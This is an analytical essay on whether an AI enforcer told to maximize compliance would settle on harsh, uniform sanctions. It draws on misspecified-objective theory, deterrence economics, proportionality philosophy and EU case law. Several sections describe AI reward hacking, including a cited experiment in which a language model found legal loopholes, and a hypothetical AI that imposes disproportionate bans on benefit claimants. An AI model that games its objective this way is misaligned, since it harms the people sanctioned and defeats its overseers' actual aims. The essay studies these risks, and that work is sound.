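# Would an AI Optimizing for Compliance Drift Toward Disproportionate Sanctions?

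## The question and the argument behind it

Automated enforcement uses software to detect rule violations and to choose or apply the response. The enforcer may be a person, an agency or an AI system. Sanctions range from warnings to fines, bans and demands for repayment. A recurring worry is that an AI enforcer told to raise compliance will settle on penalties that are too heavy and that treat small and serious violations alike, even though no one chose that policy.

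Suppose a benefits office requires claimants to report any change in their earnings within ten days. Some forget, some misread the form, and a few hide income. The office hands these cases to an AI system and tells it to minimize missed reports. The system can answer each one with a warning letter, a $200 fine or a six-month ban from benefits. With invented numbers, say the office would see 80 missed reports a month if the system always warned, 60 if it always fined and 58 if it always banned. The system would choose the ban because it leads to two fewer missed reports a month than the fine. A family may lose its home because of a six-month ban, but the system's instruction doesn't take that harm into account.

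Public agencies mostly describe something more modest than the invented office. Australia's tax office denies using AI to make compliance decisions, according to Santhebennur (2026) in *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*. A tax specialist had questioned how the office could issue, in one year, more than 84,000 director penalty notices, which can make directors personally liable for their company's unpaid tax. In Michigan, an AI tool checks food-benefit cases for mistakes before approval, but a state spokesperson told reporters that a human specialist remains responsible for every decision (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). Online platforms are closer to the invented office. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes responses to abuse ranging from no action, a strike on the author's record or a warning to more intrusive steps. It proposes replacing the hand-written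 rules for choosing among them with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions earn the best score.

### Objectives, constraints and stand-ins

Optimizing means searching the available choices for the one with the best score. The textbook chapter *4.8 Optimization* splits an optimization problem into variables, an objective function that turns each complete set of choices into a number, and a criterion, usually the highest or lowest number. In the benefits office, the variable is the response, the objective function gives the monthly count of missed reports, and the criterion is the lowest count.

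A hard constraint, such as "no ban for a first missed report", removes choices before the comparison starts. A soft constraint leaves a choice available but counts against it in the comparison. The textbook's example is exam scheduling at the University of British Columbia, with 30,000 students and 52 time slots. No timetable could prevent every student from having two exams at once, so the scheduling system capped these clashes at 30 per course section and counted any remaining ones against a timetable.

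The benefits office could do the same with harm. Suppose the system sanctions 20 people a month and the office counts each ban as a quarter of a missed report. The ban's score rises from 58 to 63, so the system chooses the fine, which scores 60. If each ban counts as only a twentieth of a missed report, the ban scores 59 and the system still bans. The size of the weight given to harm therefore matters as much as whether harm is weighted at all. When harm has no weight, the optimum is often at the limit of what the office allows, which is known as a corner solution.

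The office wants to pay the right people the right amounts, and it uses missed reports as a proxy for how well it does this. The proxy becomes misleading when something reduces missed reports but makes payments no more correct, or makes them less correct.

American food benefits are a current example. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) explain in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that from October 2027 each state must pay between 0 and 15 percent of the cost of benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), depending on its payment error rate. The rate covers overpayments and underpayments but not eligible families whom a state wrongly turns away, and no bonus for access offsets the penalty for payment errors. The budget think tank CBPP (2026) reports that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making benefits harder for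 eligible families to get. A separate federal measure, which covers wrongful denials and procedural faults, stood at 43.81 percent nationally in fiscal year 2024, according to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026).

It is unclear how much of the recent fall in enrolment comes from this incentive. FRAC points to Arizona, which lost half its caseload in about a year. But the law gives some states stronger early reasons than others to cut their error rates, and Corinth (2026), in *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*, used this difference and did not find the association expected if the incentive were driving the decline. Corinth also found that under the formula, overpaying a household raises the rate by less than underpaying it by the same amount, and a modest overpayment lowers the rate more than an accurate payment does. The same measure can therefore favour refusing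 one family and overpaying another. A flawed measure does not necessarily push toward harshness, because the direction depends on what it leaves out.

The general worry predates these systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. If the optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise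 an included attribute, and score higher, so the optimization would not have settled. In their example of a content recommender, the objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach a milder result for an agent that partly shares its designer's aims. The agent still tends to put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation does not measure, and sometimes puts in none.

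These theorems carry over to punishment only if hurting people helps the system reach its goal. If fines and bans both left the office with 60 missed reports, the system would gain nothing from a ban, and the one-step proof would not apply. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises a related doubt about Russell's sentence, which is likely to hold when maximizing takes the world to unusual values but may fail when ordinary values are enough to reach the maximum.

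Adding harm to the objective does not fully solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) identifies conditions under which an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people can still steer toward the outcome people rank lowest. How bad the results of strong optimization are depends on how often the stand-in and the goal disagree by a very large amount. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes cases where pushing the stand-in further stops helping from cases where it does damage.

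### Two kinds of score

An enforcer has several ways to influence behaviour. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, defines certainty as the probability of a legal sanction given that someone commits a crime, severity as how onerous the sanction is, and immediacy, or swiftness, as the time between the crime and the punishment. Certainty is itself a product of several probabilities: that the authorities catch the offender, that a conviction follows, and so on. The benefits system could check more files, move from fines to bans, or send its letters sooner. "Minimize missed reports" does not settle which. (Criminologists generally find likelihood the most important of the three and severity the least, as Tyler (2024) sums up the literature.)

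The office's instruction is a compliance objective, meaning a score that rises when fewer violations occur or when the office records fewer. It counts nothing else unless someone adds it. A rule-following objective is a score for applying the written rule and its stated penalty correctly, whatever people do afterwards. If the regulation prescribes a warning for a first missed report, an enforcer with this objective gets full marks for issuing the warning, even when its own data show that a ban would prevent more violations. Under a compliance objective, the warning would earn credit only for reducing actual or recorded violations. An official who asks a system to "enforce the rules strictly" could mean either objective.

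The distinction matters when explaining a harsh outcome. A claimant may lose six months of benefits because bans raised the system's score, because legislators wrote a six-month ban into the regulation and the system applied it faithfully, or because a faulty data match flagged the claimant's on-time report as missing. All three feel the same to the claimant, but only the first is evidence that a compliance objective produces harshness. The second calls for a different penalty schedule, and the third for better detection.

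### Three meanings of drift

Drift occurs when sanctions become harsher or more uniform without anyone choosing that as a policy. People use the word for three different processes, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

One possibility is a harsh optimum, where the best-scoring policy is severe from the start and the system finds it. Strictly speaking, this isn't drift, even though the result differs from what the designers expected. If a harsh optimum is the cause, the severity appears as soon as the system has learned its task and disappears when someone changes how the system is scored.

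Sanctions can ratchet up over time. When violations continue, the enforcer takes them as a sign that the sanction was too light and raises it. A pure compliance objective gives no reward for lowering it again. Noise alone could push sanctions up if the enforcer raises them after every bad month and never lowers them after a good one. The measures can be very noisy. Bauer and Schanzenbach find, for example, that the SNAP cost share will swing considerably from year to year purely by chance.

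One experiment shows how violations might persist under rising penalties. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before legislators or courts closed known loopholes, and trained a language model to score well under them. The model rediscovered about 61 percent of the historical loopholes without being told to look for them. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but left the overall share found roughly unchanged. When the researchers had each loophole patched as the model found it, the model kept finding more. An enforcer who took every new loophole as a sign that penalties were too low would keep raising them. This enforcer is hypothetical, since the researchers set the penalties themselves. The model's strategies also stayed within the letter of the rules, so a heavier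 penalty for breaking them may have little effect.

The last process is an absorbed disposition, in which a language model may pick up a tendency toward heavy punishment in training, before any office scores it on compliance. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects legal AI agents to share a handful of base models and inherit their values and habits of legal reasoning, so a tendency in one model could appear in many agencies at once. Researchers can look for this tendency by removing the compliance score. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) describes a game that comes close to this test, in which the model must choose a harsh, proportionate or lenient punishment for someone who has broken an agreement or harmed another person without justification. A model that kept choosing the harsh punishment there would not be doing so to reduce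 a violation count.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for a harsh optimum runs as follows.

1. The enforcer's score measures compliance.
2. More severity never lowers that score.
3. Severity costs the enforcer less than detection does.
4. Harm to the people who bear the sanctions does not count in the score.

Therefore the enforcer chooses the harshest sanction available.

Let *p* be certainty, *s* severity and *V*(*p*, *s*) the expected number of violations. The enforcer chooses *p* and *s* to minimize *V*, and its budget *B* must cover both detection, *c*(*p*), and punishment, *k*(*s*), so *c*(*p*) + *k*(*s*) ≤ *B*. Premise 2 means that *V* never rises as *s* rises. Premise 3 means that *k* is small compared with *c*, and premise 4 means that the problem includes no term for harm. If punishment uses none of the budget, the maximum *s* is always among the best choices. The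 economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime is the usual starting point for this kind of reasoning.

Showing that the harshest sanction is among the best options does not establish that the enforcer will choose it. If *V* stops falling at some moderate level of severity, every sanction above that level ties, and the premises do not determine which one the enforcer picks. A default setting, a small administrative cost or an absorbed disposition could tip the choice toward a harsher or a milder sanction. If punishment uses up some of the budget, through hearings and appeals for example, the harshest sanction can leave too little for detection and do worse than a milder one. The conclusion requires that greater severity keep reducing *V*, at least slightly, right up to the cap, and that punishment use a negligible share of the budget.

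If an AI optimizing for compliance does drift toward harsh sanctions, its sanctions also become uniform. When the maximum sanction is the best response to each violation considered on its own, someone who forgets a form gets the same ban as someone who forges a payslip, regardless of proportionality (the requirement that a sanction fit the gravity of the violation and the blame attached to it).

Each premise can be tested, but with different kinds of evidence. Testing premise 1 means examining the reward function, contract or performance target that sets the system's score, and any caps on what the system may do. It also matters whether the score counts all violations or only recorded ones, because an enforcer can lower the recorded count by checking fewer files, which is lax rather than harsh.

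Testing premise 2 requires cases in which severity changed and detection did not. A ban complicates the test because claimants who are off the rolls have no reports to miss, so the count of missed reports can fall even if no one is deterred. The effect of sanctions also depends on why people obey. Kolt contrasts Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about material consequences, with H. L. A. Hart's picture of people who treat the law as a standard for their own conduct. Heavier sanctions obviously influence the bad man, but it is much less clear how they affect people who already accept the rule or who forgot the form.

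Premise 3 depends on the cost of detection, which AI may be changing. Kolt notes that limited human capacity has always meant partial detection, and that AI agents could make "perfect enforcement" possible, with even the smallest infractions found and penalized. Blake reports that Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so the full cost of that detection is unknown. Cheaper detection would weaken premise 3 and give an optimizer less reason to rely on severe penalties. It would not by itself make enforcement gentler, since legislators may have set today's penalties on the assumption that most violators escape.

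Harm can also enter a score indirectly, which makes premise 4 harder to check. A platform that bans a user loses that user's advertising revenue, and an agency that bans a claimant may face an appeal. An enforcer built on a language model may also give weight to harm that its score omits, because of what it learned in training. To measure how far an agent follows its evaluation rather than its designer's aims, Wang and Huang suggest comparing its behaviour with and without the evaluation. For an enforcer, that would mean running the same violations through the system with and without the compliance score and comparing the sanctions.

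## What makes a sanction disproportionate

Most people would call a six-month ban for a forgotten form excessive, but they might not agree on why. Some would say the lapse deserves less, some that a forger gets the same ban, and some that a fine would have worked nearly as well. Berman (2020) argues that philosophers' agreement on proportional punishment is similarly superficial. They differ on what makes an offence serious, on whether a punishment can be disproportionately light, and on whether proportionality yields absolute judgments or only comparisons.

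### Proportion as a means of prevention

The Italian jurist Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), imagined a scale of crimes, from acts that threaten to dissolve society down to the smallest injustice against one person, with a matching scale of punishments. He wanted heavier penalties for crimes that did more damage and for those that people were more tempted to commit. He reasoned that if two crimes of different gravity carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the worse one when it benefits them more. At the end of the book, he also demanded that punishment be "the minimum possible in the given circumstances" (quoted in Harcourt, 2013, *Beccaria's On Crimes and Punishments*).

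In *The Rationale of Punishment*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called the bare demand for proportion "more oracular than instructive". He replaced it with thirteen rules in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. Four of them set a minimum. The punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, greater mischief justifies more punishment, the offender must have a reason to prefer the lesser of two offences, and each further bit of mischief must bring further punishment. The fifth rule sets a maximum by forbidding any punishment greater than the other rules require. Later rules raise the punishment when detection is uncertain or slow.

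Bentham held that punishment is itself an evil, and that a legislator should use it only when it prevents more harm than it causes. He would therefore ask whether preventing two missed reports a month justifies the harm a ban does to the families who lose their benefits. An enforcer that optimizes only for compliance shares Bentham's aim of preventing offences, but not his aim of doing so with as little harm as possible.

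The trouble with this account is that facts unrelated to the offender's conduct can raise the penalty. If the benefits office catches one missed report in ten instead of one in two, the same forgotten form warrants a heavier sanction under Bentham's seventh rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice*, such theories also have difficulty explaining why it is nearly always wrong to punish the innocent or over-punish the guilty. Some philosophers respond with a mixed theory, in which only people who deserve punishment may be punished, and the reason to punish them is prevention. Bentham answered the charge of harshness by arguing that a punishment too light to outweigh the profit of the offense is cruel to the public and even to the offender, who suffers to no purpose. That is a good argument against token penalties, but it doesn't explain why the person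 who is caught should be punished more because others escape.

### Proportion as fair blame

Desert theory bases punishment on what the offender has done. The penal theorist von Hirsch, in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, starts from the difference between a tax and a fine. Both take money, but only the fine expresses disapproval. If punishment expresses blame, a heavier punishment expresses more of it, so severity should follow the seriousness of the conduct. Suppose two people commit equally serious crimes, and a court gives one a longer sentence because that person seems more likely to reoffend. Even if the extra time prevents crime, the court has treated that person as more to blame than the other for equally serious conduct.

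On this view, the seriousness of an offence depends on both the harm a person did or risked and the person's culpability, so intentional wrongdoing is more serious than negligence. To compare harms as different as burglary and assault, von Hirsch asks how much each typically lowers the victim's quality of life, and he proposes measuring the severity of penalties in the same way. He also favours a modest discount for first offenders, because people are fallible and a first lapse deserves some tolerance. A warning for a first missed report fits that reasoning.

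Von Hirsch coined the terms *ordinal proportionality* and *cardinal proportionality*. Ordinal proportionality concerns how penalties compare with one another. Similar violations should receive similar sanctions, graver violations should receive heavier ones, and the gaps between sanctions should reflect the gaps in gravity. Cardinal proportionality concerns how severe the scale is overall. Alec Walen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality*, shows why ranking alone is not enough. A legislature could rank every crime correctly and still punish murder with a $100 fine, if its penalties ran from $1 to $100, or littering with 40 years in prison, if they ran from 40 to 60 years.

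The right overall level of punishment is harder to determine. Von Hirsch concedes that the amount of punishment needed to express a given amount of blame is partly a convention, so whether an armed robber should serve two years or three depends on how the rest of the scale is set. Critics can fairly ask what would be wrong with a severe but carefully graded scale. Von Hirsch replies that punishment should address people as moral agents, with the penalty giving those who are tempted an extra reason not to offend. The higher the penalties, the more the threat outweighs the moral appeal. This argument supports moderation but doesn't determine a specific level. Walen describes a workable compromise, which is to choose anchor points within broad acceptable ranges, fill in the rest by ranking, and stay toward the low end because punishment involves suffering.

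Two doubts remain about using desert theory for automated enforcement. Brooks (2025) criticizes von Hirsch's account of blaming, on which the rest of the theory depends, and it is unclear whether an automated ban for a late form expresses blame. Ranking offenses may also be less reliable for regulatory violations. Walen cites experiments by Robinson and Kurzban in which people from many backgrounds ranked thefts, assaults and deceptions with surprising consistency, even distinguishing theft from an open garage from theft by breaking into a locked house. People would probably agree as closely about hiding income, which is a deception, but not about forgetting a form.

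### Desert as an outer limit

The criminologist Norval Morris gave desert a smaller role. In *Towards Principled Sentencing*, Morris (1977) sets out two principles: no sanction should exceed what the crime deserves, and within that limit the state should impose the least restrictive sanction that achieves its purpose. Scholars call this view limiting retributivism, and many versions add a lower limit. In the benefits office example, desert might rule out the ban for a forgotten form but allow anything from a warning to the $200 fine. The office would then send the warning if it worked well enough.

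Von Hirsch objects that two people who did the same thing could receive quite different sanctions, and so different amounts of blame. Morris accepts this. He thinks equality in punishment is one value to weigh among others, and that a just sentence can treat similar offenders differently. But he does not accept all variation. He describes an experiment in which 50 federal judges sentenced the same 20 cases on paper, and the sentences for one case ran from three to twenty years. He blames this range on the lack of agreed principles.

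These limits may not hold in practice. Ristroph (2006), in *Desert, Democracy, and Sentencing Reform*, finds that ideas of desert are elastic. As American sentences grew longer, many people readily concluded that offenders deserved exactly what they were getting. Desert is also opaque, because racial bias, fear or disgust can shape a judgment presented as purely moral. McLeod (2023) adds that judges are tempted to exaggerate or ignore the limits of desert when more severity looks useful. She proposes setting the maximum deserved sentence before considering what good a penalty might do.

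McLeod's cap would be a hard constraint on an optimizing enforcer, preventing it from sacrificing desert for compliance, but the cap could still be high. Ristroph sees more hope in leaving the limits to experts such as sentencing commissions, but only if they are inclined toward restraint and politicians don't interfere. By contrast, Robinson (2003), in *The A.L.I.'s Proposed Distributive Principle of 'Limiting Retributivism'*, expects limiting retributivism to leave less room for deterrence and similar aims than its utilitarian supporters hope.

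### The legal test

European Union law's test for penalties starts with their purpose. In March 2009 Hungarian customs officers stopped a lorry driver, Márton Urbán, and inspected 15 discs from the device that records driving times. One disc lacked the kilometre reading at the end of the journey, although the reading appeared on that day's bill of lading. The officers fined him 100,000 forints, then about €332, because a government decree set that amount for every breach of the rules for these discs.

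In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber), 9 February 2012*, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied a three-part test. A penalty must be *suitable*, meaning that it can achieve a legitimate aim. It must be *necessary*, meaning that the state has no less onerous measure that is also suitable. Finally, it must strike a *balance*, so that its disadvantages are not disproportionate to the aim. The court thought the flat fine might well be suitable for improving road safety and drivers' working conditions. But the fine went beyond what was necessary, because it did not distinguish a missing number with almost no effect on safety from more serious breaches, such as a driver's failure to produce the sheets at all. By then Hungary had replaced the decree with a graduated one, which set a fine of 30,000 forints for minor breaches like Urbán's.

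Von Hirsch distinguishes this kind of means-and-ends reasoning from proportionality in sentencing, which compares the penalty with the past conduct. EU law uses both. *Tot Poenae Quot Delicta?* (Fädler, 2025) explains that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires the severity of a penalty to match the seriousness of the offence, and that the court applies this requirement to administrative penalties that are criminal in nature.

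The necessity step gives limited protection against harsh penalties. In the benefits office, the fine leaves 60 missed reports a month and the ban leaves 58. If a milder measure counts as an alternative only when it works equally well, the fine doesn't qualify and the ban passes. The balance step is then needed to judge whether two fewer missed reports a month justify taking away six months of benefits. A system that checks necessity but skips balance could approve nearly any penalty that slightly improves compliance.

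### Uniformity and consistency

Fairness requires consistency, which means treating like cases alike. The fault here is uniformity, or giving unlike cases the same sanction. The Hungarian decree was consistent, since every driver who left out a kilometre reading owed the same fine. It was also uniform, because drivers who committed much more serious breaches owed that amount too.

Courts have long struggled to sentence consistently, which explains much of the interest in software. Morris describes sentencing councils, in which federal judges discussed each other's cases before passing sentence. Before the discussions, sentences in one district differed by an average of about 45 percent of the mean, and the councils reduced disparity by only about 4 percent. The legal scholar Vincent Chiao has proposed an algorithm that would learn from past sentences and show each judge how colleagues had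 treated similar cases.

Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, grants that a sentencing algorithm would probably reduce variation between sentences, but denies that the result would necessarily be fairer. Suppose a crime deserves one year in prison, while judges give anything from one year to five and average three. An algorithm that pulls every sentence toward three years helps offenders who would have served five, but harms those who would have served the one year they deserved. Ryberg thinks average sentences are likely to exceed deserved ones, because modern desert theorists widely hold that actual sentences for many crimes are far too severe. Consistency among an enforcer's decisions is therefore weak evidence of proportionality, even when the enforcer sorts cases by seriousness.

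### Hard cases

Suppose an office charges $5 for every kind of violation. Nobody suffers much, but someone who forges a payslip pays the same as someone who posts a form a day late. This violates ordinal proportionality without being too harsh, and if a penalty can be disproportionately light, the forger's is too lenient. Bentham would tolerate some of this uniformity, because his thirteenth rule is to drop distinctions that add more confusion to the law than they are worth, since people cannot respond to differences they don't remember. A flat $5 is easy to defend if all the violations are petty, but not if they range from lateness to forgery.

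Small fines can add up to a disproportionate penalty. Austrian law punishes several administrative offences separately and adds the fines together, whereas German law allows only one fine when a single act breaks several rules. In *Maksimovic*, a 2019 case about wage records and work permits for posted workers, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Austrian fines with a fixed minimum and no upper limit on the total were disproportionate. The fines came to more than €13 million, according to KPMG's *European Union* (2019). In a later case about drivers who could not produce their record sheets, the court treated all the missing sheets as one infringement with one penalty, which could be heavier when more sheets were missing. An enforcer that detects every infraction could ruin someone without imposing a severe sanction, so proportionality depends on each person's total as well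 as the sanction for each violation.

A lawful penalty can also be imposed on an innocent person. Suppose the benefits office warns people who forget a form and fines people who hide income, and a faulty data match leads it to fine a woman who reported everything on time. The schedule of penalties is proportionate, but on a desert view her fine is still excessive. A smaller fine would reduce her loss but would still wrong her, because she deserved no sanction.

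The last case is a flat fine on rich and poor. A $200 fine is not equally severe for everyone if severity means how heavy the sanction is for the person who bears it. Under Bentham's sixth rule, judges should take such differences into account. Finland does so with "day fines", which vary with a person's daily income and number of children (European Commission 2009). Von Hirsch would measure severity by a penalty's typical effect on quality of life, not by each offender's sensitivities. That is easier to administer but can hide a large difference between a comfortable household and one that is behind on rent. An automated enforcer that measures severity in dollars would treat the flat fine as equally severe for both, perhaps without anyone having noticed the choice.

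### How much deterrence can supply

If proportionality followed from deterrence, a well-informed enforcer would set proportionate sanctions without being told to. Miceli (2016), in *On proportionality of punishments and the economic theory of crime*, uses the standard economic model to test whether it does follow. A person who would gain *g* from a violation commits it when *g* exceeds the expected fine *pf*, where *p* is the probability of being caught and *f* is the fine. Each violation does harm *h*. With *p* fixed, the authority chooses *f* to maximize the total of *g* − *h* over the violations that occur. Because this total includes offenders' gains, the authority does not aim to stop every violation.

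The best fine makes a person indifferent to offending when their gain equals the harm to others. A person is indifferent when their gain equals the expected fine, *pf*, so the best fine satisfies *pf* = *h*, which gives *f* = *h*/*p*. When detection is certain, *p* is 1 and the best fine equals the harm. If the harm is $200, someone who would gain $150 complies, which is right because the violation would harm others more than it benefits the offender. Someone who would gain $300 commits the violation and pays the fine. A lower fine would allow some violations whose harm exceeds their gains, and a higher one would deter some whose gains exceed their harm.

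Now suppose the office catches one violation in four. A $200 fine then costs violators only $50 on average, so people who gain as little as $51 still break the rule. If people respond only to the average cost, the fine must rise to $800 to bring that cost back up to the $200 of harm. Those who are caught then pay four times the harm they did, partly because others escaped. Miceli notes that this seems less unfair for repeat offenders, who may be paying for their own undetected violations.

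The formula can also set a higher fine for a less harmful violation. If every violation is equally likely to be detected, the fine rises with the harm. But suppose a forgotten report does $100 of harm and the office catches 10 percent of them, while a forged payslip does $600 of harm and the office catches 80 percent. The formula then sets the fine at $1,000 for forgetting a report and $750 for forging a payslip. Letting the authority also choose the detection rate further weakens the link between fine and harm.

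A compliance objective leads to a different fine from the harm-based one even when detection is certain. The objective is based on the number of violations, not on what violators gain, so a $200 fine is too low if someone who could gain $300 is still violating the rule. To prevent every violation, the fine must exceed the largest gain anyone could make, divided by *p*. Better detection would lower that fine but would not by itself bring it down to the harm.

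Deterrence supports parts of proportionality. Beccaria's argument supports harsher penalties for graver violations, at least where offenders choose between violations. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* gives a forward-looking reason to cap penalties, which is that a punishment that is too harsh hurts the offender more than future compliance requires. But this reason applies only to an enforcer that counts the offender's suffering. The economic model has no rule against punishing the few who are caught more harshly to make up for the many who escape. Miceli concludes that people value proportionality in its own right, and that it usually prevails when it conflicts with deterrence.

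### Measuring disproportion

These accounts disagree about foundations, but they point to three signs that an auditor could look for in an enforcer's records.

One sign of disproportionate sanctions is that graver violations don't reliably receive heavier ones. An auditor can test for this by taking pairs of cases that differ in gravity and counting how often the graver one received the heavier sanction. The share is close to 100 percent in a well-ordered system and zero if every violation draws the same ban. People other than the enforcer should rate the gravity, preferably without seeing the sanctions, because a system that rates its own cases could rate a forgotten form as grave and punish it heavily. The ratings will still be imperfect. *Knowledge Problems and Proportionality* argues that governments have nothing like market prices for determining how much punishment a crime warrants,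 and that some disparity may be inevitable. It is therefore more informative to compare the system with human enforcers on the same cases than with a perfect score.

**Penalties can be too close together.** An enforcer that bans people for 170 days for a forgotten form and 180 days for a forged payslip ranks the two offenses correctly but punishes them almost equally. To detect this, the auditor should compare the average penalty at each level of seriousness. Variation within a level may show only that the enforcer is inconsistent.

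One way a sanction can be disproportionate is by being harsher than the mildest one that works. Judging this requires evidence about what a milder sanction would have achieved, ideally from trying one, and a decision about what counts as working. If the benefits office will accept 62 missed reports a month, the fine is enough and the ban is excessive, but if it will accept at most 59, only the ban is enough. Someone should set that threshold before the results come in and be able to defend it.

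A system can show one sign without the others. The $5 fine for everything fails on ordering and spread but may be no heavier than necessary, while a carefully graded set of long bans can pass on both and still be far too harsh. To catch the hard cases, the auditor should add up each person's sanctions over time and measure the burden on that person as well as the amount. The auditor should also check separately for mistaken findings using the original evidence, because the enforcer's own records don't distinguish a fine on an innocent claimant from any other fine.

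## Why a simple model of deterrence recommends the largest penalty

An enforcer can deter people by catching more of them or by imposing heavier penalties on those it catches. Catching people takes staff, computing and time, while a legislature can raise a fine tenfold at almost no cost. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 paper that revived the economic study of law enforcement, Becker (1974) worked out the consequences of this difference in cost.

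### Fewer checks, larger sanctions

In the simplest version of the model, as in Miceli's, a risk-neutral person breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected sanction, *p* × *s*. A 50 percent chance of losing $200 and a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 deter such a person equally, because both cost $100 on average. If only the product matters, the enforcer can halve its checks and double the sanction without changing behaviour. This saves half its checking budget, and it can do the same again until the sanction reaches whatever limit the law or the offender's wealth sets.

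*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives a short proof. Suppose the best fine were smaller than everything the offender owns. The state could raise it a little and cut spending on detection so that the expected fine, *p* × *s*, stayed the same. Everyone would behave as before and the state would have money left over, so the smaller fine could not have been the best one. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's version of the advice was to "hang offenders with probability zero", as quoted in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011).

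Becker's authority minimizes the sum of three losses, rather than caring only about compliance. These are the harm that offences do beyond what offenders gain, the cost of catching and convicting people, and the loss from punishing them. The last includes what offenders suffer, minus anything other people receive, such as the money from a fine. If deterrence were the only aim and detection were free, the authority could catch nearly everyone and set the punishment just above what the offender gains. In this model, penalties far above that gain come from the cost of detection, not from the aim of compliance itself.

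Counting offenders' suffering does not change the result as long as everyone is risk neutral. If prison terms become ten times as long and a tenth as many people serve them, the total number of years in prison is the same. Polinsky and Shavell show that the longest possible term is still best under risk neutrality. The argument for a harsh optimum assumed that harm to the people punished does not count in the score, but in the simplest model the conclusion holds without that assumption. Counting this harm in the score may therefore not be enough to moderate an enforcer.

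### A worked example

In a simple example, 1,000 people could each gain $100 from a violation, and an enforcer pays $10 for each check. Checking a violator always exposes the violation, and people comply if they would only break even by violating. The enforcer compares two policies.

| | Frequent checks | Rare checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a check | 50% | 1% |
| Sanction | $200 | $10,000 |
| Expected sanction for a violator | $100 | $100 |
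| Number of checks | 500 | 10 |
| Cost of checks | $5,000 | $100 |

Everyone complies under both policies, but the one with rare checks saves $4,900. Since nobody breaks the rule, nobody pays the $10,000 penalty, so the larger threat seems to harm no one.

False findings change this. Suppose the enforcer wrongly finds a violation in 2 percent of the innocent people it checks. With frequent checks, 1 innocent person in 100 loses $200, and with rare checks, 1 in 5,000 loses $10,000, so the expected loss is $2 either way. In a group of 1,000, that means about ten $200 mistakes every round or one $10,000 mistake every five rounds. An enforcer that adds up average losses would rate the two policies as equally harmful, even though most households could recover from losing $200 but many could not recover from losing $10,000.

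False findings also weaken deterrence, as Stigler (1974) pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. People who comply now lose $2 on average, while violators lose $100. Breaking the rule costs only $98 more than obeying it, so all 1,000 people would violate to gain $100. To restore compliance without more checks or fewer mistakes, the enforcer has to raise the sanction to just over $204 under frequent checks, or just over $10,204 under rare ones. A compliance optimizer would therefore respond to its own mistakes by raising the sanction for everyone it finds guilty, including innocent people.

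Becker thought that the savings from rare detection helped explain the severe punishments of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries in English-speaking countries, where the authorities caught few offenders. Cutting the police saves money that voters can see, without an obvious increase in crime if harsher sentences keep the expected punishment constant. Polinsky and Shavell recommended higher fines on the same reasoning, arguing that in areas like tax enforcement the state could double its fines, spend less on enforcement and keep deterrence where it was. American tax authorities audited about 1.7 percent of individual returns in 1995 and usually charged a penalty of 20 percent of the underpayment, so a taxpayer who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay back about two cents.

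### Corrections an optimizer would find for itself

Economists have proposed many reasons to set penalties below the maximum. Some involve lost compliance or higher costs for the enforcer, so an optimizer with good data would account for them even if it didn't care about the people it punished.

**Offenders may respond more to certainty than to severity.** Becker reports that judges widely believed this. In his model, it means that offenders like risk, so a small chance of a heavy punishment deters them less than a large chance of a light one with the same average. Replacing checks with severity then leads to more violations, and the best policy combines moderate levels of both. Suppose the 1,000 people ignore any chance of a check below 5 percent. A 1 percent chance would then deter nobody. The cheapest policy that works is 50 checks, at a cost of $500, with a sanction of $2,000. An optimizer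 would find the 50 checks, but it would have no reason to choose a $2,000 sanction over a $10,000 one, because both produce full compliance.

Becker's result can hold even with more realistic psychology. Dhami and al-Nowaihi tested it with two theories that fit experiments better than the standard one. In rank-dependent utility, people distort probabilities. In prospect theory, they also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and give losses more weight. Becker's result held under both, in a model with no upper limit on penalties. In the usual versions of these theories, people exaggerate small chances, which makes rare, heavy penalties more frightening. The result fails in the example above because people ignore small chances instead. Which assumption is closer to the truth is an empirical question.

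**Offenders have limited wealth.** If each person owns $1,000, a fine of $10,000 deters no better than a fine of $1,000. The enforcer must then check with 10 percent probability, which costs $1,000. Compliance data would reveal this limit, but the best fine would still take everything the person owns. The enforcer might also use sanctions other than fines. Polinsky and Shavell recommend setting fines as high as possible before using prison, because prison costs society more. A ban may cost a platform or agency very little, so an optimizer that ignores the burden on the banned person has no similar reason to try fines first.

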